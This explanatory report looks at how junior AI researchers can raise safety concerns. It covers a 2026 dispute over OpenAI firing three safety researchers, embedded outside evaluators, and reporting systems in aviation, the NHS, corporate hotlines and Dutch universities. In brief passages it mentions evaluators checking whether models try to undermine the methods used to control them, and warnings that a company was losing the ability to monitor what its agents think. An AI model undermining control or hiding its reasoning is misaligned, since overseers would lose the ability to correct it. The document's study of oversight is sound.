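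On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the three researchers' Signal messages with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

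Each of the three reports a different conversation about why.

| Researcher | Age | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikita Balesni | 27 | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared OpenAI's intellectual property |
| Tomek Korbak | 32 | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Jasmine Wang | 28 | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

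All three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests, according to the Associated Press (2026).

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising a concern. Its research leaders wrote on 9 October that the breach of trust went "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", Financial Express reported. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling wasn't limited to their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ. It told the Wall Street Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but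 that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the mailbox, so it is unclear what she did wrong.

Some of this is compatible with the researchers' version. Balesni could have had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and still have broken a rule by doing so on Signal. An employer can also fire someone both for a real breach and because it was tired of their criticism, so both accounts could be partly true.

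The source of the leak is still unknown. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three deny being the source for The Information. Greenblatt also denies giving confidential information to reporters. METR, which has since hired Greenblatt, declined to comment on the dismissals. OpenAI hasn't published any evidence that the three leaked anything.

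OpenAI might have good reasons for not saying more. Publishing what an employee mishandled could reveal the secret, and companies usually keep personnel matters private. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi accepts that OpenAI may face legal and ethical obstacles to saying more, but also reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have a strong incentive to deny it. Employees can therefore learn very little from OpenAI's denial, even if it is true.

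The dispute also shows that a written ban on retaliation does little to establish whether retaliation happened. OpenAI's policy forbids punishing people for raising concerns in good faith, and the company says it followed that policy, but no one can verify this without seeing the evidence.

### From October to December

OpenAI stood by its decision to fire the three but agreed with the requests in their open letter. They had asked the company to embed outside safety auditors, keep its models monitorable, preserve open discussion between its researchers and other safety experts, and set clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations.

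On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked him to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also asked him to say by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

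Much less is known about another case in the same letter. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, the two employees took the right problem to the right people, and it made no difference. Their seniority isn't public, and there is no report that OpenAI punished them.

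OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to the lawmakers by early December 2026. No independent review of the dismissals seems to have become public, and none of the three appears to have sued. A lawsuit could force both sides to produce documents, but it would be slow, and a settlement could keep the documents private.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the suit as being about loss of control over the company's models. Bonta counted 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, and blamed a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. Evidence about how managers treated internal warnings might emerge in the case, even if the dismissals aren't part of it.

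The clearest change in policy came on 16 November, when OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work inside the company as assessors. It had already run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood Research, Hindustan Times reported. In September Altman had promised such assessors "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether its models try to undermine the methods used to control them.

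The assessors in OpenAI's new safety program will be of limited use to an employee with a private concern. OpenAI has approved a list of staff they may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to meet people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

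Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose the first-year researcher worked at OpenAI and wanted to tell Apollo about the release report. Her first message could lead to a call to her employer if she weren't on the approved list. If she were, she could point the assessors to the logs, and they might confirm the mismatch without relying on her word. But they are studying whether models resist control, so a description of a hacking test may be outside their scope.

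In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures. A newcomer can more easily check whether a topic is excluded than find out whether she herself is approved to share information, and asking about a topic attracts less attention.

### What the dismissals mean for talking to outsiders

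If the researchers are right, OpenAI fired people for conversations it had authorised or even assigned to them. If OpenAI is right, three specialists who dealt with outside safety groups as part of their work broke rules the company considered clear. Either way, a junior researcher would be unwise to rely on a general understanding that she may talk to a particular expert. She would need written permission that covers the expert, the subject, the documents and the app she uses.

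A researcher who doesn't want her employer to know about her concern can't ask the company for permission to raise it. She can ask a general question through a service such as Third Opinion, or speak to a lawyer under privilege. Using her own phone doesn't guarantee privacy. OpenAI asked to see personal phones, and an employee who refuses such a request may look guilty or lose her job. A lawyer could tell her in advance what she would have to hand over.

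Disappearing messages carry a different risk. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they do protect someone whose phone is stolen. But they also destroy the record that could prove a researcher shared nothing confidential, leaving her unable to disprove an investigator's suspicions about an empty chat.

The dismissals can also deter staff who don't know which side to believe. In the earlier decision rule, the first-year researcher put the chance of reprisal for going to her manager at 0.15 and the harm at 40 weeks' pay, an expected cost of 6 weeks' pay. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she now puts the chance at 0.30 if the three researchers are telling the truth and still at 0.15 if OpenAI is, and thinks the two equally likely. Her estimate rises to 0.225 and the expected cost to 9 weeks' pay. This increase would occur even if OpenAI were entirely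 honest, because she can't see the evidence.

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute and was repeating what others told him, so his account is weak evidence of how widespread the fear is. An anonymous survey of OpenAI's staff could measure that. A reviewer trusted by both sides could also examine the evidence for the dismissals privately and report only whether it justified them, which would protect any real secrets.

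In all three disputes that ended with someone leaving, the company said it objected to what the person did while raising a concern, not to the concern itself. Google cited an email, and OpenAI cited a shared document in 2024 and the handling of information in 2026. Companies need rules about such things, but people who raise concerns write more emails and share more documents than people who keep quiet, so an employer that looks for a breach is more likely to find one.

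### Collections of cases

The AI Whistleblower Initiative has collected 22 cases, and a March 2026 study examined 30 whistleblower cases. The study found retaliation in 17 to 20 of its cases (57–67%) and found that fear played a role in at least 13 (more than 40%). Some cases may be in both collections, so adding the totals could count them twice.

With so few cases, the retaliation rate depends heavily on how each one is coded. Gebru's departure is retaliation if Google fired her for the paper, but perhaps not if she resigned. Jones kept his job, but Microsoft's lawyers made him delete a letter, which a strict coder might count as retaliation. The OpenAI dismissals came too late for the March study, but they could noticeably change the rate in a hypothetical collection of 30 cases, 17 of them with retaliation. Adding the three researchers as three cases of retaliation gives 20 out of 33,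 or 61%. Accepting OpenAI's account and coding them as not retaliation gives 17 out of 33, or 52%. If the three are treated as a single case, the rate is 58% with retaliation and 55% without.

The share of cases that involve fear also can't show how many people stay silent out of fear, because a collection of whistleblowers includes only people who spoke up. The share could even fall as fear grows, if only the boldest still come forward.

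### Two figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission

In its campaign to publish company policies, AIWI states that about 75% of successful whistleblowers and 95% of people in recorded retaliation cases had first reported internally. It attributes both figures to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Readers often take them together as proof that internal reporting is dangerous.

The 75% figure comes from the SEC's annual report to Congress for 2021. It refers to award recipients who were current or former employees of the company they reported. It includes some who never reported internally because they understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. The 95% figure is harder to trace to a published count, so it deserves less weight.

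If both figures described the same population, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the SEC. The odds of having reported internally first would be 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, among people who suffered retaliation, compared with 75 to 25, or 3 to 1, among successful whistleblowers. Dividing 19 by 3 gives about 6.3.

But that calculation is valid only if award recipients report internally as often as everyone else who reports misconduct, and there is no reason to think they do. The SEC pays awards only when a tip leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. Someone whose company fixes the problem after an internal report usually has nothing left to report to the SEC, so the award figures leave out many people for whom internal reporting worked.

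If 95% of people who report misconduct start internally, the odds of having started internally are 19 to 1 both among all reporters and among those who suffered retaliation. Internal reporting then carries no extra risk. If the share is 98%, the odds among all reporters are 49 to 1, and internal reporters are only about 0.4 times as likely to suffer retaliation as the others. Nobody has measured this share, and a small change in it can turn the sixfold increase in risk into a decrease.

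Internal reporting may still be riskier in some cases, because the SEC accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer and an employer can't punish someone it doesn't know about. But many people who first report internally later go to the SEC, and their employer may be reacting to the second report. The two percentages can't separate these effects. They also cover financial misconduct at companies of every kind and don't distinguish junior from senior staff, so they are a poor basis for the first-year researcher's choice of channel.

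### Concerns that never become cases

The collections of AI cases have a similar and probably worse problem. If the researcher's manager had thanked her, rerun the test and corrected the release report, there would be no lawsuit, open letter or news story. Journalists rarely hear about concerns that a team settles quickly, and nobody has much reason to tell them.

An invented example shows how much this could distort a retaliation rate. Suppose staff at AI companies raise 1,100 concerns over several years and suffer open reprisals in 100 of those cases, or 9%. One in five of the cases with reprisals becomes public (20 cases), but only one in a hundred of the other 1,000 does (10 cases). A researcher who finds all 30 public cases will calculate a retaliation rate of 67%, which is the top of the range in the March 2026 study and about seven times the true rate.

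The bias can also work in the opposite direction, because some retaliation stays hidden. A manager may punish someone by giving them a weak reference or not renewing their contract, and the person may never find out why. Others sign a settlement that forbids them to talk. If 300 of the 1,000 quieter cases in the example ended in these ways, the true rate would be 36%, but the public collection would look the same.

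Junior staff are especially likely to be missing from these case reports. The press covered Gebru because she was well known, and the three OpenAI researchers partly because they had helped to investigate a famous attack. It is unlikely to cover an intern whose internship ends without a job offer, even if she lost the offer because she questioned a test. She may not be able to prove why she lost it, and she has more reason than a well-known researcher to worry that the dispute will be the first thing a future employer finds when searching for her name.

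## Experiments and records from medicine, aviation and corporate hotlines

Case reports can't show whether a hotline or an adviser makes people more likely to speak up, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without it. A company could test this by giving a confidential adviser to a randomly chosen half of its new researchers and comparing how many real problems each half reported. No AI company appears to have published such a test.

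Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked for lessons about AI, but their cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They suggest that a whistleblower programme would work better if it paid rewards, protected people who report, accepted anonymous reports, advised people deciding whether to report, and had enough staff and money. These suggestions are plausible, but 30 cases can't show how many more people would come forward if a government adopted them.

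The closest evidence comes from outside AI, and only some of it concerns junior staff. Medical researchers have run experiments on whether people challenge a colleague's mistake, and reporting channels in aviation, England's health service and large American companies have years of records.

### Teaching people to challenge a colleague

In the medical experiments, doctors or nurses treat a simulated patient alongside someone who makes a deliberate mistake, and researchers watch who objects. Many courses teach the "two-challenge rule", under which a person should object again if the first objection gets no proper answer. In *Speaking Up Against Hierarchy* (2020), for example, 83 nursing students each had to question a senior nurse who gave wrong information about where to inject a patient, and then voice the concern again.

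Pian-Smith and colleagues taught the rule to anaesthesia residents, qualified doctors still training in their specialty. In simulated operations, the residents had chances to challenge surgeons, nurses and other anaesthetists. Their speaking up improved, according to *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020). But Pian-Smith and colleagues had hoped for much higher scores, because they had told the residents to expect chances to practise speaking up.

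A randomised trial of a similar workshop found no benefit. Raemer and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, studied 71 practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions who were taking a mandatory crisis management course. Thirty-five attended a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation, and the other 36 attended it afterwards. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each caused a problem. The researchers analysed videos and found no statistically significant difference in how the two groups responded to any of the three problems.

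With groups this small, the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. O'Donovan and McAuliffe report that only 25% of participants spoke up to the fellow anaesthetist. If the true rate was 25% in both groups, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 percentage points, so a workshop that raised the rate to 35% would probably have appeared ineffective.

The Boston participants were also established specialists, so the result doesn't show that training fails for juniors. In *Challenging authority during an emergency* (2017), Friedman, Perelman, McLuckie and colleagues compared two kinds of training for anaesthesia residents. Those who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor's decision did better in a simulated emergency than those who had learned only general teamwork. Trainees may have more to learn than specialists, or they may be keener to do what an instructor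 has just taught them.

In the discussions after the Boston simulation, participants most often blamed their silence on uncertainty about the issue, stereotypes of others on the team, familiarity with the person they would have challenged, respect for that person's experience and the repercussions they expected. They also said that familiarity and a second opinion had helped them speak up. Mistakes in a simulator don't hurt anyone and objecting to them is unlikely to end a career, so doubt and politeness seem to be enough to silence many people. This is one of the better arguments for giving a junior researcher someone to consult before she speaks to her manager.

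Changing what people say about speaking up may be easier than changing what they do. O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed 14 interventions and found mixed results. In one course, interns watched videos of senior doctors recalling how they had struggled to be assertive as interns. Afterwards the interns had a more positive attitude to speaking up to seniors, but their behaviour in practical exercises hadn't improved significantly. An AI company that surveys its interns after a training session could therefore get encouraging answers without receiving more reports of safety concerns.

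Most of these courses try to make the junior person braver. *Maybe I'm not that approachable* (2022) argues that researchers have neglected the senior person's part in keeping others silent. In 13 simulations with a total of 39 colleagues, obstetricians deliberately made errors of judgement or behaved unprofessionally, without the colleagues knowing it was an act. Twelve senior doctors then discussed in interviews how leaders encourage or discourage objections. A company could do something similar with managers who sign release reports.

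A senior person may also fail to notice an objection. In *Facing hierarchy* (2022), eight obstetrics residents worked with a supervisor whose decision endangered a simulated mother and her baby. Some only repeated the clinical information, while others presented it in a way meant to sway the supervisor. Similarly, the first-year researcher might tell her manager that the logs list no software tools and believe she has raised a concern, but her manager might hear only a remark about the logs.

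These experiments are a poor guide to reporting channels because the participants had no hotline to call and only minutes to react to a mistake in front of them, while the researcher has weeks to worry about a mistake whose cause she doesn't know. A company could run a closer test by giving new staff a mock release report that doesn't match its logs, telling half of them about a confidential adviser, and recording who raises the problem and with whom. If 25% would speak up without the adviser and 40% with one, the company would need about 150 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several companies might have to run the test together to recruit enough new staff.

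### Aviation: reporting to someone other than the regulator

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, hit a mountaintop after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

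The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted a way to collect and share such warnings. It realised that people wouldn't trust a system run by the agency that could punish them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. It therefore asked NASA, which has no part in enforcing aviation rules, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and agreed to pay for it. The system opened in April 1976 and works like this:

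1. A pilot, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else sends NASA a report about a safety problem. It can be about the person's own mistake or somebody else's.
2. An analyst who knows that branch of aviation reads the report and removes anything that could identify the person, while keeping the important details of the event.
3. If the report suggests a wider hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organisation with the authority to deal with it. NASA doesn't verify reports and can't order anyone to act.
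4. Some reports go into a public database. FAA's *Business Rules* puts the share at less than 20%. NASA also prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter.

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 260 from mechanics. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 246 reports. The figures don't separate new pilots from captains, so it's impossible to tell from them how much juniors use the system.

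The system appeals to people partly because reporting can benefit them. The FAA may not use a report to NASA as evidence against the person who made it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine the person or suspend their licence if they sent NASA a report within 10 days. According to NASA (2021), the violation must also have been accidental and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years.

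NASA's promise of confidentiality has exceptions too. NASA passes reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice, with the reporter's identity attached. It tells people not to send such reports, but a newcomer who hasn't read the rules could give her name to an investigator by mistake.

The waiver applies only to the FAA's penalties and doesn't bind an airline. The aviation lawyer Tyler Conklin describes a similar limit in the Aviation Safety Action Program, a separate FAA programme for airline employees. Unless a union has negotiated better terms, employers can still investigate and discipline people who report through that programme, except when the report is the only source of the information. A pilot who reports to NASA is protected from her employer mainly because NASA doesn't reveal her name.

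This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy the system for AI, because nobody licenses AI researchers and so no regulator could offer them a comparable waiver. Even if one could, the waiver wouldn't help a first-year researcher who has broken no rule and is afraid of her manager. It would help a colleague who had accidentally copied the wrong paragraph into the release report. A company could promise, without a regulator's permission, not to discipline anyone who reports an honest mistake of this kind within 10 days.

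NASA says the reports helped bring about several safety measures, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. It also admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Flying has become safer since 1976 for many reasons, including better aircraft and training, so that number can't be worked out from the safety record.

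### Guardians in England's health service

England's National Health Service (NHS) relies on local Freedom to Speak Up Guardians instead of a central office. A nurse who doesn't want to raise a concern with her manager, or has tried without success, can contact her organisation's guardian, who listens in confidence, helps get a timely response from whoever is responsible, and makes sure she hears what happened. More than 1,500 guardians work in hospitals, hospices and other organisations.

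The table uses figures from the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026). "Perceived detriment" means the person believed they had suffered harm for speaking up.

| Year | Cases | Anonymous | About patient safety or quality | Perceived detriment | Would speak up again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 | 17.7% | 32.0% | 5.1% | Not given |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 | 12.6% | 23.0% | 3.4% | 85.3% |
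| 2022/23 | 25,209 | 9.4% | 19.4% | 4.0% | 83.2% |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 | 11.6% | 17.8% | 2.9% | 79.6% |
| 2025/26 | 37,770 | 12.4% | 17.5% | 2.9% | 75.9% |

Most people who go to a guardian give their name, so they seem willing to trust someone who promises not to pass it on. But the share who report anonymously has risen for three years. The share who say they would speak up again has fallen by more than nine percentage points since 2019/20, mostly because more people answer "maybe" or "I don't know". Only about 27% of cases in 2025/26 included an answer to that question, and people who had given up on the process may not have replied.

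The 2.9% rate of reported harm is far below the 57–67% retaliation rate in Beri and Baker's 30 cases. Much of the gap is probably because guardians also record cases that hospitals settle quietly, which rarely become public. But 2.9% may be too low, because guardians can record harm only if the person mentions it.

Some NHS staff seem to doubt that speaking up will achieve anything even when they aren't afraid to do it. In the 2025 NHS Staff Survey, 71.1% of staff felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55.5% trusted their organisation to address them, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025 – March 2026*. At least 15% of staff must therefore have felt safe but lacked that trust, which suggests that people can think speaking up is futile without fearing it. The figures don't show how many people stay silent as a result, and Edmondson's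 factory study gave some reason to doubt that futility matters separately from fear.

The evidence about less secure staff is more worrying. In a review the Office published in March 2026, 60.4% of temporary workers felt they had no voice in the NHS. Many described poor inductions and a fear of losing future shifts or placements. They had access to guardians, so having a channel wasn't enough. Interns and contractors at AI companies similarly depend on their next placement.

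Students brought 313 cases in 2025/26, or 0.8% of the total. It is impossible to say whether students used guardians less than other people did without knowing how many worked in these organisations. The Office counts newly qualified nurses together with experienced ones, so its figures don't show how often the new ones come forward either.

The government is keeping the guardians but not the national body that trains and supports them. The National Guardian's Office planned to close in June 2026, following the government-commissioned Dash Review. Guardians' employers will take over some of its work and NHS England will take over other functions, while the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, will oversee the arrangements. The standard NHS contract for 2026/27 still requires organisations to have a guardian. Guardians sometimes have to challenge their own employers, and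 may miss having an outside body to support them.

An AI company could easily appoint a guardian, although the guardian, like an ombudsperson, would need access to someone who understands AI tests. The company would find it harder to match the caseload of existing guardians, who average about 25 cases a year each. If only two people a year visited a company's guardian, colleagues might notice who they were and guess why they went.

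The range of cases NHS guardians handle also gives some cover to the people who speak to them. In 2025/26, 41.3% of cases involved inappropriate attitudes or behaviour and 40.7% involved workers' own safety or wellbeing, with some cases counted in both categories. A manager who sees a nurse talking to the guardian therefore can't assume that the nurse is reporting a danger to patients. If a company's channel accepts only reports about safety rules, anyone who learns that someone has used it also learns what the report was about. The company could provide cover similar to the NHS's by having one person handle all kinds of concern, including bullying, overwork and unsafe models.

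### Corporate hotlines and lawsuits

When an employee uses a corporate hotline, the outside firm that runs it forwards her report to the company, without her name if she prefers. A manager or compliance officer then reviews the report, decides whether the evidence supports it, and records the outcome.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. The reports dealt with matters such as accounting, harassment, workplace safety and theft. Welch explained in *Security Magazine* that the data covered 2004 to 2017 and came from NAVEX. That company also runs Anthropic's hotline. Stubben and Welch looked at how many reports each company received, how much information the reports contained and how often managers reviewed them.

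Companies that received more hotline reports went on to have fewer serious lawsuits and government fines, and paid less when they had them. *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), by the same two professors, gives figures from an earlier version of the paper. It compares companies whose hotline use differed by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely values vary. The company with heavier use had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, it had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4% less.

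These are correlations, and good management could produce them even if hotlines did nothing. Suppose well-run companies receive 20 reports a year for every 1,000 employees and face two lawsuits each, while badly run ones receive 10 reports and face four. More reports would then go with fewer lawsuits. But if the badly run companies persuaded their staff to make 20 reports and ignored those reports, they might face as many lawsuits as before.

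Stubben and Welch's own results give some support to this explanation. Companies that used their hotlines more were more profitable, and companies with weaker corporate governance were less likely to use them actively. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, but managers' willingness to listen is hard to measure.

The study weakens the idea that a busy hotline means a company is in trouble. Companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits, whereas they should have had more if serious misconduct were the main cause of both. The earlier version also found no evidence that companies with busier hotlines had more reports to regulators. These findings may somewhat reassure an AI company that is reluctant to publish its number of internal reports because a high number might look bad.

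Hotlines suit junior staff in some ways, because anyone can call and employees don't need to know which executive to approach. But Stubben and Welch had no access to names or to the text of the reports, and their published results don't show how many reports came from junior staff. Several AI companies have copied the technology. They would find it harder to copy the way ordinary complaints are handled, because an accountant who has never met anyone involved can check a suspicious invoice, but the only people able to judge a test of an AI model may be the ones who ran it.

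Lawsuits are also a poor measure of whether a hotline prevents harm from AI. An employee who suffers harassment knows who did it and can sue, but if someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients may never learn that a model was involved, let alone that it was badly tested. A hotline could therefore prevent many such attacks without reducing the number of lawsuits against the company.

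### A reporting system for the AI industry

Suppose the first-year researcher could report to an AI version of NASA's system, run by a body that no developer controlled. An analyst would remove the names of the company and the model, leaving a short warning that a release report had described a model as having software tools during a test when it had none. The body could send this warning to every developer and suggest that they check recent release reports against the logs.

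If they all did, her company might find the error during a check that its competitors were also running. That would give her the same kind of cover as random checks, without her company having to promise her anything.

But it works only when a warning still makes sense without its details. Her other complaint was that the test was too weak to justify the release. To judge that, a reader would need to know what the model could do, how many attempts it had and what safeguards the company planned. Those facts might let people in the industry recognise the model, and only four people at the company know them all.

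Similar events are also far more common in aviation. Many crews fly the same approach to the same runway, so one confusing instruction can produce a dozen reports, none of which points to a particular pilot. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a report about an unusual test might be the only one of its kind that year, so analysts would struggle to tell whether it reflected a pattern or one person's mistake.

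They would also need to agree on what to count. Everyone accepts that an airliner shouldn't fly below the minimum altitude charted near a mountain, but AI has few standards like this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes among its criteria whether official incident reporting covers near misses, hazardous situations and precursors of major risks, but someone still has to decide what a near miss is. They could sensibly start with events that people can check, such as a test the company didn't run as described or a safeguard someone switched off. Disputes about how much testing is enough would need a separate process, perhaps like the one the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has for its own staff.

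Secrecy would make it harder for an AI reporting body to show people that their reports matter. NASA's newsletter gets more than 1.5 million reads a year, and a pilot can find her own near miss in it with the identifying details removed. An AI reporting body couldn't publicly describe a weak safeguard while attackers could still exploit it. It might be able to tell only the developers, and a junior researcher who heard nothing for months could conclude that nobody had read her report.

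The body would have trouble finding analysts too. NASA uses retired controllers and mechanics as well as active and retired pilots as analysts, and forbids them to have a continuing job with the FAA, an airline or a similar organisation. Plenty of experienced pilots meet that condition. But frontier AI is so new that most people who understand the latest tests still work for the companies that run them, and many who have left own shares in those companies.

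A harder choice is whether reports should lead to punishment. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis to improve incident reporting under the EU's AI Act by separating it from liability and giving investigations to independent authorities, as aviation does. Beri and Baker instead want a whistleblower office to uncover companies that break the rules. The threat of a large fine would give a company more reason to look for whoever sent a report, but a company that misled the public on purpose would have little to fear if reports could never lead to penalties.

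Governments could set up one body for learning from mistakes and another for enforcing the law. A junior researcher would then have to choose between them before knowing whether she had found a mistake or a crime. Under a rule on crimes like NASA's, the first body would pass her report to the authorities with her name on it if her manager turned out to have broken criminal law by falsifying the release report.

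## Comparison of institutions: companies, universities and public bodies

Junior AI researchers work at companies, at universities as doctoral students or postdocs, and at government AI institutes or non-profit evaluators such as METR, where they test models. A doctoral student usually has no equity to lose, but she may need one professor's approval to graduate. A government tester is harder to dismiss than an intern, but in Britain she could go to prison for disclosing her findings to someone who isn't authorised to receive them.

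The table compares typical jobs, mainly in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany. Individual contracts differ.

| | Frontier company | University | Government AI institute | Non-profit evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person depends on | Salary, equity, a manager's reference, sometimes a visa | A supervisor's approval and reference, salary or stipend, sometimes a visa | Salary, references, often a security clearance | Salary, references, the employer's grants and access to models |
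| Security of employment | Low in the US, higher in Europe | Fairly high until a fixed-term contract ends | High after probation | Depends on funding |
| Who controls publication | The company | The researchers, though a supervisor can block a student's paper | The government | The evaluator, within its agreements with developers |
| Who receives a concern | Manager, compliance office, executives, board | Supervisor, confidential adviser or ombudsperson, integrity committee | Manager, designated official, outside watchdog | Manager, director, board |
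| Is an independent adviser required? | Usually no | No, but Dutch and German universities must appoint advisers of their own | Usually no | Usually no |
| Who can overrule management | The board, or a regulator or court within its powers | The university's board, or a court | Ministers or agency heads, or a court | The board, or a court |

### Confidential advisers at Dutch universities

Dutch universities appoint confidential advisers under a national code of conduct for research integrity. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences presented a new version of the code on 20 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Bergshoeff, 2026, *Nieuwe gedragscode voor wetenschap benadrukt ‘eigenheid en autonomie’*). The new version makes universities responsible for protecting researchers from improper internal or external pressure. In the consultation draft, *Conceptversie NGWI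 2026 voor raadpleging* (2025), the advisers' tasks include discussing questions and worries, advising on complaints, mediating, and supporting people through formal procedures.

Under Maastricht University's regulations (2025), the executive board appoints these advisers for four years and can reappoint them for another four. They must be academics with an unblemished reputation, and can't be deans, heads of research institutes or members of the committee that judges complaints. These rules make an adviser fairly independent of a student's supervisor, although the two could still be longtime colleagues. The adviser isn't independent of the university, because the board makes the appointment and can end it early if it finds the adviser's performance "dysfunctional".

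Some people seem to prefer a confidential adviser from outside their institution. At Delft University of Technology, 353 people took concerns about behaviour or the organisation to confidential advisers in 2025. Two of the eight advisers were external, and they supported 132 of those people (37%), according to *Jaarverslag 2025 Vertrouwenspersonen TU Delft* (Aghaee, Ahrens and colleagues, 2026). This may instead be because the external advisers had more time.

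Only 39 people went to Delft's separate advisers on research integrity. Research misconduct may be rarer than bullying, or people may find it harder to recognise or report.

### One concern in the Dutch system

Suppose the first-year researcher were a doctoral student at Maastricht instead of a company employee, and her supervisor published a paper that misdescribed a hacking test the same way the release report did.

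She can start with a confidential adviser, who must keep what she says secret and can act for her only with her consent. If she agrees, the adviser might ask the supervisor which run the paper describes. If there was a later run with all the tools, that could settle the matter, perhaps within a week.

Otherwise she can complain to the university's academic integrity committee. The code covers questionable practices and minor shortcomings as well as serious misconduct, so she doesn't have to prove that anyone lied. But she must sign the complaint and attach evidence. The committee acknowledges it within two weeks and tells the executive board and the dean. If it takes the case, it sends the complaint to her supervisor, so the person she depends on most learns that she made it. The supervisor has three weeks to respond and can ask for two more.

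An anonymous complaint goes forward only if the board sees a compelling reason and someone can investigate the facts without the complainant's help. The logs might meet the second condition, but they would also identify her if she was the only student who ran the test.

The committee can demand documents and hold a hearing, which both sides normally attend together. It has ten weeks from receiving the complaint to advise the board, and can extend this by four weeks. If some of the data are secret, two independent people inspect them in confidence and tell only the committee what they found. A frontier company could use the same arrangement for its test logs, so that an outsider could check a disputed result without the logs leaving the company.

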